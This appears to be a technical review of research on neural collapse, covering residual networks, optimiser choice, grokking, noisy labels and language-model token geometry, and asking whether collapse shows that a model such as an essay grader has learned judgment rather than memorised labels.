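This explanation uses no information about the examples except how many have each label, so it applies equally to photographs, essays or noise, and to labels that record quality, length or a coin toss. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found collapse in networks they trained on random labels. To the extent that the model describes real networks, collapse should be about as probable under memorisation as under judgment. That puts the likelihood ratio near 1, which counts against the argument's second premise.

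Real networks don't have free representations, and weight decay normally acts on all of a network's weights instead of its representations. Zhu and colleagues compared the two penalties on a ResNet. On MNIST, accuracy on new images was 99.57% with the penalty on representations and 99.60% with ordinary weight decay. On CIFAR-10, it was 77.92% and 78.42%. The networks collapsed comparably either way. Fixing the readout as a simplex before training also didn't reduce accuracy, so a network apparently doesn't have to learn the readout's arrangement from the data.

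### Deep networks with residual connections

Critics have called the model of free representations too simple, because training moves real representations differently and because how hard a representation is to produce depends on the inputs. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) answered part of this criticism in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* by studying two modern kinds of network in full, ResNets and the transformers which large language models use. They proved that the global minima of such networks are approximately collapsed. The distance from full collapse shrinks as the network gets deeper, roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks of layers.

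The proof depends on residual connections, which add a block's input to its output so that each block only has to compute a small change. For example, a network can multiply a number by e^a using L blocks that each multiply it by about 1 + a/L. The penalty on these weights is proportional to L × (a/L)² = a²/L. With a = 1, a²/L is 0.1 for ten blocks and 0.01 for a hundred. A deep enough network can therefore move its representations almost anywhere with almost no penalty, as the simpler model assumes.

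In the proof, separate groups of blocks move the training examples to their places one at a time. This is a mathematical device, and there's no reason to think trained networks work this way. But a network built like that would be a lookup table for its training set and still come arbitrarily close to the best possible value of the training objective. Global optimality therefore can't show that a network has found a rule that carries over to new cases.

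The theorem requires balanced classes and identical labels for identical inputs. The second condition excludes the pretraining of language models, where one context can have several continuations. If each block contains two linear layers, weight decay must also become weaker as the network gets deeper. The theorem describes the best solution, not the one that training finds, so Súkeník and colleagues also trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews. Collapse generally became stronger with depth, as they had predicted.

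Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They placed several linear layers, without residual connections, on top of free representations and trained without weight decay. With three such layers and at least four classes, or two layers and at least six classes, collapse is no longer the best solution, though it remains a local optimum.

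The reason is that each layer multiplies the previous layer's output. A simplex spreads a layer's weight evenly over K − 1 directions, whereas a flatter arrangement concentrates it in fewer directions, so the scores shrink less with each multiplication. For matrices of fixed size, the final scores are proportional to (K−1)^(−L/2) under collapse and r^(−L/2) for an arrangement with r equal directions, where L is now the number of linear layers. With ten classes, three layers and r = 2, the flatter arrangement produces scores about 9.5 times larger. In the limit of very many layers, the best arrangement of the kind analysed puts the classes at the corners of a regular polygon. With ten classes, neighbours would then be only 36 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in a simplex.

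Width has the opposite effect from depth. In very wide networks, random starting weights push early training towards the simplex. Garrod and colleagues confirmed both tendencies in ResNets with extra layers attached. The representations filled fewer dimensions when more layers were added, and generally filled more when those layers were wider.

The two theories are compatible. With residual connections, a network can form a good arrangement in its early layers and pass it through the rest almost unchanged, so extra depth does no harm, whereas without them every layer has to multiply its input by its weights. Garrod and colleagues suggest that residual connections may explain why collapse is so common in practice. Most networks in the original study had them, and VGG, the closest to Garrod and colleagues' own set-up, showed the weakest collapse. The explanation seems plausible, but they leave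 testing it to future work.

### The choice of optimiser

Zhu and colleagues found collapse with three different training algorithms and concluded that it happens with any algorithm. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) overturned that conclusion with more than 3,900 training runs. The important comparison is between Adam and AdamW, which both adapt the size of each weight's adjustments during training. Adam adds weight decay to each adjustment before rescaling it, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step and so no longer minimises the sum of loss and penalty in Zhu's theorem.

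The table below shows the final values for a ResNet trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the simplest of the three algorithms. The NC2 column measures the remaining distance from the simplex, and the NC3 column measures the remaining distance from alignment, so lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
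| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

All three networks reached almost zero training error. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues gradually shifted the weight decay from AdamW's form to Adam's while keeping the total constant. Collapse became steadily stronger, but accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. Networks trained on the same data to nearly the same accuracy can therefore have quite different geometry. AdamW is a common choice for training language models, so if a language model doesn't show neural collapse, the reason may be its optimiser and not what it has learned.

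Some of the properties can also occur without the others. In the AdamW run with the best alignment, NC1 fell to 0.01 and NC2 to 0.14, both among the lowest values for any optimiser, while NC3 remained at 0.49. NC4 held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other properties did, so it provides very little information beyond the number of training errors.

Researchers have not agreed on how low NC1 must be for a network to count as collapsed. Zhao and colleagues compare each value with the value at the start of training and with the lowest they observed. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, uses a cut-off of 0.01 for some networks and 0.05 for others. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, Rupa's measure stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although training accuracy had reached 100% by epoch 10. The networks collapsed only after Rupa switched to squared-error loss,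 and only when weight decay was neither too weak nor too strong.

Rupa's figures aren't directly comparable with Zhao's, because Rupa defines NC1 as tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), as do Súkeník and colleagues. For the three-class example before collapse, that formula gives 0.094 instead of 0.083. The difference can be much larger when examples vary in directions that don't separate the classes.

Collapse therefore needs quite specific conditions, none of which concerns what the labels mean. *Linguistic Collapse* lists three: at most one more class than dimensions, classes of equal size, and labels without noise. Weight decay of a suitable kind and strength, enough training, and either a shallow readout or residual connections also help in practice. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) adds that the shapes in the theoretical work depend on the constraints researchers impose and on how they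 model the representations. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse and proposes a way to build it in.

### What the angles cannot show

Even a perfect value of −1/(K−1) can be meaningless, because subtracting the global mean forces part of the result. Let v_1 to v_K be the centred class means. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

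0 = ‖Σ v_k‖² = Σ ‖v_k‖² + Σ_(j≠k) v_j·v_k

If they all have length r, the first sum on the right is Kr². The second has K(K−1) terms and equals K(K−1)r² times the average cosine. The two sums add to zero, so the average cosine must be −1/(K−1), whatever the network has learned.

Suppose a model sorts essays into four grades but gives "exceptional" and "strong" the same mean, (1, 0), and "fair" and "limited" the same mean, (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3. This is the simplex value for four classes, even though the means don't separate "exceptional" from "strong" or "fair" from "limited". In a real simplex, every pair has the same cosine. When the means have equal lengths, the average cosine alone therefore can't show whether they form a simplex. Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much the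 cosines vary and how far each one is from −1/(K−1).

With three classes, equal lengths determine every angle. Since v_1 + v_2 = −v_3, taking squared lengths gives 2r² + 2r² cos θ = r², where r is the common length and θ is the angle between v_1 and v_2, so cos θ = −1/2. The 120-degree angles in the worked example follow from the equal lengths, so they are not additional evidence of collapse.

With two balanced classes, nothing is left to find out. The global mean lies halfway between the class means, so

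μ_1 − μ_G = (μ_1 − μ_2)/2 = −(μ_2 − μ_G)

The two centred class means have equal length and point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1). This holds for every network whose class means differ, including an untrained one with random weights. The five-text model from the start of this report satisfies this simplex property (NC2) perfectly but still misclassified text E. For any classifier that sorts equal numbers of good and bad examples, the property has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so observing it is not evidence for or against the model having learned evaluative judgment.

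The readout's weights are not much more informative than the class means. Zhao and colleagues proved that under SGD with suitable weight decay and cross-entropy loss, the sum of the readout's weight vectors shrinks to zero exponentially fast, whatever the data. With two classes, the two weight vectors therefore also end up opposite each other.

Alignment and variability can still differ between two-class models. In the five-text model, the readout weights are (1, 0) and the line between the class means runs along (3, 2), so the cosine between them is only 0.83. NC1 for the four training texts is about 0.07. But with two classes, the pseudo-inverse in the NC1 formula keeps only the direction of the line between the two means, so variation at right angles to that line doesn't affect NC1. A model could use those other directions to record how good each "good" text is, or what it is about, and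 NC1 could still be zero.

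## Whether collapse tells learning from memorising

Neural collapse is evidence of learning only if it appears less often in networks that have memorised their labels. Theory gives little reason to expect this difference, since the loss depends on the inputs only through their representations. But real networks can't place representations freely, and some experiments link collapse to success on new data.

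### Robustness and grokking

Papyan and colleagues reported better robustness and small gains in accuracy when they discovered neural collapse. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an image that will alter a network's answer. On 100 test images per network, the necessary change was larger at the end of training than when the network first stopped making training errors. Most of the improvement in robustness came between those two points. The mean improvement was about ten times the median, so a minority of the networks must account for much of it.

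Both benefits fit premise 2, but the study trained every network on real labels, so it had no memorising networks for comparison. Grokking provides a comparison within a single network. A network that groks first fits its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, and begins to get the new ones right only much later, often after tens or hundreds of thousands more training steps. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) noted that grokking and neural collapse both happen after training error reaches zero.

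*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) presents the strongest case for a connection between collapse and learning. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST from unusually large starting weights, a set-up that produces grokking, and tracked how far the training images lay from their class means. This spread fell as accuracy on new images rose, not earlier, when the network fitted the training images. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner.

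Their explanation starts from a limit on the error rate for new examples:

P(error) ≤ Σ_c p(c) Σ_(k≠c) 1/(1 + m_ck²/V_c)

Here p(c) is the share of examples in class c, and V_c is the variance of new examples of that class around their own mean. The term m_ck is the distance of that mean from the boundary between classes c and k, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. All distances are relative to the longest representation. With two classes and m = 0.5, reducing V from 0.25 to 0.025 lowers the limit from 50% to 9%.

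Sakamoto and Sato then limit how much the variance of new examples can differ from the variance of training examples. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples per class, but it grows with the size of the network's weights. Finally, they show that collapse can take much longer than fitting. If η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and ε the target value, fitting takes on the order of (1/η) log(1/ε) steps and collapse takes on the order of (1/(λη)) log(1/ε). With λ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, collapse takes about 100 times as long.

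This explains well why collapse and generalisation can occur together. It doesn't make collapse a sign of generalisation, because the error limit also requires the means of the new examples to lie on the correct sides of the boundaries. If the labels are random, new images labelled A and new images labelled B come from the same distribution, so the two groups have the same mean. That mean can't be on the correct side for both groups, however tightly the training images cluster.

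Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, also used grokking but reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic problems such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. Their measure of clustering began to improve while the network was still only memorising, then improved sharply when the network began to generalise.

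The disagreement about timing may come partly from how collapse is measured. Han and colleagues divide the spread within classes by the squared distance between class means, so their measure can show more collapse when the means move apart, even if no cluster gets tighter. Sakamoto and Sato divide by the squared length of the longest representation, which better isolates the tightening of clusters. The tasks and networks also differ, so neither result refutes the other.

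Han and colleagues tried to prevent collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that favoured spread within each class and class means that were close together. The clusters loosened and the angles between the means moved away from those of a simplex, but accuracy on new images stayed the same. Collapse is therefore unnecessary for generalisation, at least in that network.

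They argue that relative flatness, which measures how little the loss changes when the readout weights change slightly, adjusted for the weights' size, matters more. Penalising flatness throughout training held CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 60%, compared with about 78% without the penalty. They also prove that full collapse leads to flatness as the readout weights grow, which would explain why the two often occur together.

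### Collapse on random labels

Premise 2 concerns whether a network can collapse without learning, so the fact that a network can learn without collapsing doesn't settle it. Zhu and colleagues tested premise 2 directly by giving every CIFAR-10 image a random label, then training ResNet-18s and plain four-layer networks of several widths.

Networks that were wide enough memorised all the labels, and their representations collapsed. Narrower networks made more training errors, and their representations collapsed less. Collapse increased with how completely a network fitted its labels, even though there was no general pattern to learn.

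This supports the likelihood ratio near 1 expected from the theory, at least for wide networks with no training errors. The ratio could be higher for a narrow network or a short training run, because real labels are usually easier to fit than random ones. But a network that fits its labels poorly also makes training errors, which an investigator can count without looking at geometry.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments with real labels support the same conclusion, because the networks all collapsed but still differed notably in accuracy on new images. The researchers explain that infinitely many networks can give the training images the same collapsed representations but treat other images differently.

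### Collapse on new examples

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran, argues that much of the confusion comes from failing to say which examples collapse. It considers only NC1, the gathering of examples at single points, and defines three versions of it:

| Version | What happens as training continues indefinitely |
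|---|---|
| Train collapse | Every training example reaches the point for its label |
| Weak test collapse | Every new example reaches one of the K points, but not necessarily the right one |
| Strong test collapse | Every new example reaches the point for its most probable class |

Both kinds of test collapse must hold for training sets of every size, which makes the strong version practically impossible. Even a network trained on ten photographs would have to place every new photograph at the correct point, so anyone could derive the best possible classifier from its representations.

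A classifier can show weak test collapse without giving good answers. Hui and colleagues describe a simple way to produce it by adding layers that turn any trained classifier's decision into a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. Every new input then has one of K representations, but the decisions stay the same, so even an essay grader that decided by coin toss could show weak test collapse.

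Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The training images usually came close to collapse, though a noticeable spread remained in some settings. The test images never came close to collapse by either the strong or the weak measure.

When the researchers increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the two kinds of collapse moved in opposite directions. The test images clustered more tightly and accuracy on them improved, but the training images clustered less tightly. Ranking these networks by collapse on their training data would have put the least accurate on test images first. Hui and colleagues note that they stopped training at a fixed loss, and that with unlimited training they would expect the spread of the training images to reach zero for every dataset size.

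They also tested transfer. On MNIST, they trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones, saving copies along the way, then trained each copy further to recognise all ten digits. On CIFAR-10, the first task was to separate animals from vehicles and the second was to identify eight specific kinds. In both cases, copies that had collapsed more on the first task did worse on the second. Those copies had presumably also trained for longer, so collapse may not be the whole cause, but it could plausibly hurt transfer by discarding distinctions the second task needs. If ten kinds of image collapse into two groups of five, no later readout can get more than 20% of the kinds right. Similarly, if an essay grader fully collapsed new essays into "good" and "bad", a readout could reach at most 50% accuracy on four equally common grades.

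However, earlier work by Tomer Galanti and others, cited in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023), found that collapse does extend to new examples and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that those results show tighter clustering with more data, which isn't collapse at a fixed sample size. The dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Both sides can agree that new examples cluster better in better classifiers. Collapse also correlates with generalisation in small language models.

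### Wrong labels among right ones

Real training sets, such as a set of graded essays, usually contain some bad labels. A network can learn a general rule from the data and also memorise the exceptions. In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) studied how these exceptions affect the geometry of the network's representations. They trained large networks on pairs of classes from four image datasets, corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of the labels.

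They measured memorisation by how far each corrupted training image lay from the mean of the test images in its true class, and dilation by NC1 on the test images. With cross-entropy loss, the square root of NC1 rose roughly linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was not too large. A likely reason is that when similar cat images have different labels, the network has to exaggerate small differences between cats, which also moves new cat images further apart.

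Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, reduced memorisation and generally improved accuracy. It did not change how much dilation came with a given amount of memorisation. Memorisation therefore affects the geometry, but Nguyen and colleagues found this effect in the test images, whereas neural collapse is normally measured on the training images.

*Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) also seems to find a sign of memorisation in the training data. In networks trained with 40% of the labels flipped, NC1 was between 2.06 and 2.30, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 after training on clean labels. The class means still formed an almost perfect simplex, scoring about 0.99 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorised examples resist collapse and stay scattered outside the class structure.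 This appears to conflict with Zhu's finding that networks collapsed when every label was random.

Three differences could reconcile the results. Wide networks can fit exceptions that narrow ones can't, longer training gives the network more time to separate mislabelled images from the class they resemble, and a smaller share of wrong labels leaves more correctly labelled data to outweigh them. But width and training time can't explain much here, because Zhang and colleagues report that their networks memorised nearly all the flipped labels.

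The share of wrong labels could explain the numbers if NC1 groups images by their true labels. Imagine a ten-class network that has collapsed perfectly according to the labels it trained on, so that every image sits at one corner of a simplex. If 40% of the labels in each class are flipped evenly to the other nine, then 60% of the true cats sit at the cat corner v and the rest are spread over the other corners. The corners sum to zero, so the average of the other nine is −v/9. The mean of the true cats is therefore

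0.6v + 0.4 × (−v/9) = 0.56v

The same holds for every class, so the true-class means form a smaller but still perfect simplex. If a is their length relative to the original corners, NC1 by true label is ((K − 1)/K) × (1 − a²)/a². This gives:

| Share of labels flipped | Length a of true-class means | NC1 by training label | NC1 by true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.24 |
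| 20% | 0.78 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At 40%, the predicted value is 2.02, or 2.24 with the simpler formula that Rupa uses. Zhang and colleagues' range of 2.06 to 2.30 is close to both. Their networks may have collapsed almost completely by training label. The flipped images would then look scattered only because they sit with the classes they were assigned to. The last row is for fully random labels over ten classes, as in Zhu's experiment, where the images collapse by training label and the true classes have no separate means.

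On this reading, NC1 computed using true labels detects memorised errors. But anyone who has those labels can detect the errors directly by counting how many wrong labels the network reproduces. The simplex doesn't distinguish learning from memorising, since it was nearly perfect both with clean labels and with 40% of them wrong.

### Finer classes inside a collapsed one

Collapse is never complete in practice, and the small remaining variation can contain a lot of information. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The standard measures showed collapse into five clusters, but within each cluster the two original classes formed separate groups, and traces of these groups remained after 1,000 epochs.

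To measure how much information had survived, Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five groups in two, without showing it the original labels. They then trained a linear readout on the ten resulting groups. After they matched the groups to the original class names, this readout classified more than 93% of test images correctly, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

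The groups also reflected how similar the images were. In a network trained on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. This variation, which NC1 counts as leftover spread, is a more interesting sign of what the network has learned than collapse itself, because the five labels alone could not have produced it.

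This fine structure shows that a network is sensitive to real differences between images, but the network may still have memorised labels. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, which gave 20 labels. A network can learn the ten real classes, but it can only memorise which random half an image belongs to. The representations eventually moved towards 20 clusters, and the ten real classes remained visible.

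In a model that grades essays, such groups within "good" might reflect merit or only topic. They also might not form at all. Yang and colleagues found this fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

### Whether held-out geometry adds anything

Collapse on training data barely distinguishes learning from memorising, so a defender of premise 2 might measure it on held-out data instead. This works better, because memorised noise widens held-out clusters and random labels can't produce correct clusters of new examples. But held-out accuracy already detects both problems.

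The earlier table shows how closely accuracy and NC1 can be related. Suppose a ten-class network maps each new example exactly to one of the ten class means, with 90% going to the right one and the errors spread evenly. The arithmetic is the same as for 10% flipped labels, so NC1 computed with the true labels is 0.24. When weak test collapse is complete and the errors are spread evenly, accuracy determines NC1, so NC1 adds no further information.

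When new examples don't fully collapse, their spread gives some extra information about how close they lie to the boundaries. This information resembles the model's confidence and could help predict which answers a small disturbance would change. But Hui and colleagues caution against treating the link between spread and accuracy as a discovery, because a network with widely spread test examples will almost inevitably make noisy decisions.

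Zhang and colleagues tried a more elaborate measure, which counts loops in the arrangement of held-out examples within each class. It gave 28 for one network and 16 for another, a difference that their accuracies of 96.6% and 96.3% did not reflect. When they repeated the comparison from two other random starting points, the difference of 12 became −3 and 2. The count also varied between 16 and 26 depending on how often they paused training to evaluate the network, because this changed the random order of the training data.

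Training collapse may be more useful to a developer who already knows that a particular kind of network groks. Sakamoto and Sato suggest tracking the spread within classes to decide whether further training is worthwhile. A developer who does this has seen similar networks generalise as they collapsed, and is relying on that experience as much as on the geometry.

### A geometry that accompanies inference

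Another kind of structure is more likely to distinguish a general rule from stored answers. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) had language models play a game with four nonsense words. The model answered "left" or "right" for each word, then saw the correct answer and a reward. At unannounced moments, all the correct answers reversed.

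After a reversal, a player who has only memorised the answer for each word must relearn all four, while one who has worked out that there are two sets of rules can switch all the answers after a single mistake. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the model's answers the first time each new word appeared after that mistake. They counted a session as showing inference if those answers were right significantly more often than chance.

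They then examined how the model represented the current set of rules, using two measures from neuroscience. For cross-condition generalisation, they trained a probe on some words to tell the two sets of rules apart, then tested it on other words. For parallelism, they compared the directions in which different words' representations moved when the rules changed. If "baf" moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and "teq" moves from (0, 2) to (1, 2), the movements are parallel, with a cosine of 1, and a probe trained on "baf" also works on "teq". If "teq" instead moves to (−1, 2), the cosine is −1 and the probe fails.

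The table compares sessions with and without inference in open-weight Llama and Qwen models:

| Measure | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: probe on the same words | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Rules: probe on other words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Rules: parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word identity: probe across rules | 0.992 | 0.994 |

The models represented each word's identity in either case, but with inference their representation of the rules carried over better from word to word. This differs from neural collapse, which would bring all the words under one set of rules to a single point and erase their identities. It is also more relevant to premise 2, because separately memorised answers give no reason to expect the directions to match.

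The differences are modest, though. A probe could identify the rules for other words 75% of the time even in sessions without inference, perhaps because the prompt contains the history of the game. Larger models also showed inference more often and tended to have stronger geometry, so part of the difference may be due to model size.

Zeng and Wang therefore trained the models further on examples of the game, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. In a separate experiment, they trained the models only to make the relevant directions parallel, not to predict the game's text, and that share rose to 43.2%. Applying this second kind of training to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first inference trial by about 21 percentage points. Applying it to the lower layers raised accuracy by about 5 points, which was not statistically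 significant.

This is much better evidence than a correlation, because changing the geometry changed the behaviour. But the training had to group the representations by the hidden rules to make the directions parallel, so it also gave the models information about which rules were in force. Some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the geometry.

One could run a similar test on a model that grades essays by training a probe to separate strong from weak history essays, then testing it on biology essays. Success would be evidence that the model had not just memorised grades or learned a cue specific to history. It would be much weaker evidence against reliance on a cue such as length, which could be related to quality in the same way in both subjects.

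## What language models show instead of full collapse

The models people most often use as judges are language models, which developers first train to predict text rather than grade it. A text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model turns the text so far (the context) into a representation, and the readout gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This is a classification task with one class per token. Full neural collapse would mean that all contexts with the same next token share one representation.

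### Why next-token prediction prevents collapse

*Linguistic Collapse*, by Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan, adds a fourth condition for collapse to the three already described, that training must continue past zero error towards zero loss. Next-token prediction meets none of the four conditions, including on TinyStories, the collection of simple AI-written stories that Wu and Papyan used as training data.

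The stories use 29,233 different tokens, but the widest model in the study had 1,024 dimensions, too few for its class means to form a simplex. Token frequency also varies greatly, with a mean of about 16,000 occurrences and a standard deviation of more than 32,000, so frequent tokens contribute much more to the loss than rare ones.

Ambiguous contexts are a more basic obstacle to full collapse. Over half of the text sequences start with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. A model gives identical contexts identical representations, so it can't place this one at both the comma's class mean and the class means of the other tokens that follow. Its average loss on this context is lowest when it gives the comma a probability of 0.75, and that loss is still at least 0.56. More training wouldn't lower this minimum, and most language models go through their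 training text only a few times.

Theory predicts a different shape for contexts with several possible continuations. In earlier work, a table of which tokens follow which contexts determines how the representations are arranged. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on this work and argues that the table's main mathematical components correspond to concepts. The arrangement still depends on the data's next tokens, but it can reflect meaning because contexts with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations.

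### What changed with scale

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with between 3.4 million and 205 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). To separate the effect of collapse from that of size, they also compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in held-out loss among these copies that a straight-line fit to the property accounts for. The p-value is the probability of a link at least that strong if the property and the loss were unrelated.

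| Property | Larger models and more training | R² at fixed size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spread within classes (NC1) | Improved | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means (NC2) | Improved | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles between means (NC2) | Became less equal | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread of means over a sphere | Improved | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of readout and means (NC3) | No consistent change | 0.32 | 0.006 |
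| Equal alignment across tokens | Improved | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Readout picks nearest mean (NC4) | Mostly improved | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Five of the seven links pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and three pass the stricter threshold of about 0.007, which is fairer for seven tests. Equal alignment across tokens improved with model size and correlated with lower loss across the 230 models, but the correlation vanished among models of the same size, so size probably explains it. The surviving links are reasonable evidence that some collapse-like properties accompany better prediction. But they come from one small model design trained for a single epoch, and predicting held-out children's stories is a very different task from grading essays.

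The improvement in NC1 may be partly an artefact of how it is measured. Wu and Papyan divide the squared spread within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means. Doubling every coordinate multiplies the squared spread by 4 and the fourth power by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value although the shape hasn't changed. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, describes being misled by the same kind of measure. An earlier version reported a 145-fold improvement with size in the Pythia models, but a factor of 64 came from the number of dimensions alone. With the standard measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed. This explanation fits Wu and Papyan's findings that extra width reduced their measure more than extra depth did and that class means grew longer in wider models.

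### Similarity that appears and then fades

Ambiguity matters less in long contexts, because a passage of a thousand tokens almost never occurs twice. Nearly every long context therefore has just one next token in the training data, and the theory of free representations predicts that the model will arrange its representations only by next token. Yet trained language models also represent similarities of meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) investigated this puzzle in *Structure Before Collapse* by training small transformers on three artificial languages.

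The simplest language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each of its 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade such as dark red, and a shape variant such as small circle. The correct output is a single token like "red circle". The loss treats this token as no more similar to "red square" than to "blue star".

The researchers compared the models' representations with two ideal patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share, so a red circle has similarity 1 to a red square and 0 to a blue star. In the simplex pattern, only inputs with the same label are similar. After 30 epochs, the largest model's representations followed the semantic pattern, and in some models the correlation with it came close to 1. By epoch 10,000, the largest model's representations had moved most of the way to the simplex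 pattern. The largest models showed both patterns most clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early semantic pattern.

A simpler model helps explain the sequence. It adds up one learned vector for each input token and scales the sum to length 1. Dark red and light red each occur with all four red labels, so early training pushes them towards the same mix of readout vectors. Zhao and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that the first training step favours the semantic pattern, while the best final solution is the simplex. If the sum is not scaled, the semantic pattern remains.

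Labels alone could not produce this early geometry, just as they could not produce the finer classes that Yang and colleagues found inside collapsed ones. But in an essay grader, the geometry could reflect an essay's topic as easily as its merit.

The other two languages add unequal frequencies and nested grammar. Their semantic patterns also peaked early and then weakened, though less completely. The narrowest models kept more of the pattern in the nested language. It is doubtful that the same fading happens in ordinary language models, because these transformers saw the same few examples thousands of times.

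### Where the variance goes in real models

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For every token that occurred at least 50 times in a sample of Wikipedia text, the study collected the representations at the positions just before it, one layer below the top. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into ten categories according to their mean representations. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

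total = spread within each token + spread of tokens within a category + spread between categories

Suppose each representation is a single number, the sum of three independent parts: +1 or −1 for the category, +1 or −1 for the token, and +3 or −3 for the context. The variances are 1, 1 and 9, so context accounts for 82% of the total and the other two for 9% each. Real models look much like this:

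| Model | Context within token | Token within category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, whose class means lie almost along one line, the between-category share was 4% to 12% and the within-token share was 79% to 91%. Neither share changed consistently with model size. Extending the analysis from about 500 tokens to more than 24,000 made little difference.

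Even the small amount of category structure needs a control, because clustering makes groups look distinct in any elongated cloud of points. Abrahao therefore generated random points with the same covariance as the real token means. The random points reached 57% to 92% of the real value on a measure of how much better the clusters were than shuffled ones, so most of the apparent grouping on that measure would also appear in points with no linguistic content. The comparison is deliberately strict, because the covariance already contains some effects of the categories.

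### A lower bound on the spread

Abrahao argues that the large within-class variance stores information the model needs, rather than being collapse that more training would complete, and proves a lower bound for categories of two tokens.

Take a category containing only "he" and "she". Let q be the probability that the model gives to "he" in a particular context, given that one of the two comes next, and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the information that the context gives about the choice, measured by how far q typically departs from q̄. Let D be the average squared distance of the representations from their mean, and R the largest allowed length of u, the difference between the readout vectors for "he" and "she". Then

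D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof has three steps:

1. If context is informative, q has to vary. A standard inequality gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄) I.
2. The model computes q by passing the score u·h, plus a constant, through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. The variance of the score must therefore be at least 16 times that of q.
3. The score can vary only if the representation h varies, and Var(u·h) ≤ R²D.

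For example, suppose "he" has a probability of 0.9 in half the contexts and 0.1 in the rest. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). With R = 1, the bound requires D to be at least 1.47. The two scores are about 2.2 and −2.2, which require D to be at least 4.8, so the bound is correct but loose. If context made no difference to the choice, I would be zero and all the representations could coincide.

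The theorem in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* is weaker than the title suggests, because it rules out exact collapse when context matters but not near-collapse. Doubling R cuts the minimum spread to a quarter, so a model with longer readout vectors can make the same predictions with tighter clusters. The bound also applies to absolute spread, whereas NC1 measures spread relative to the distance between categories. The theorem doesn't limit that distance, so NC1 can fall even if the spread stays the same. For categories of more than two tokens, the general version is a conjecture.

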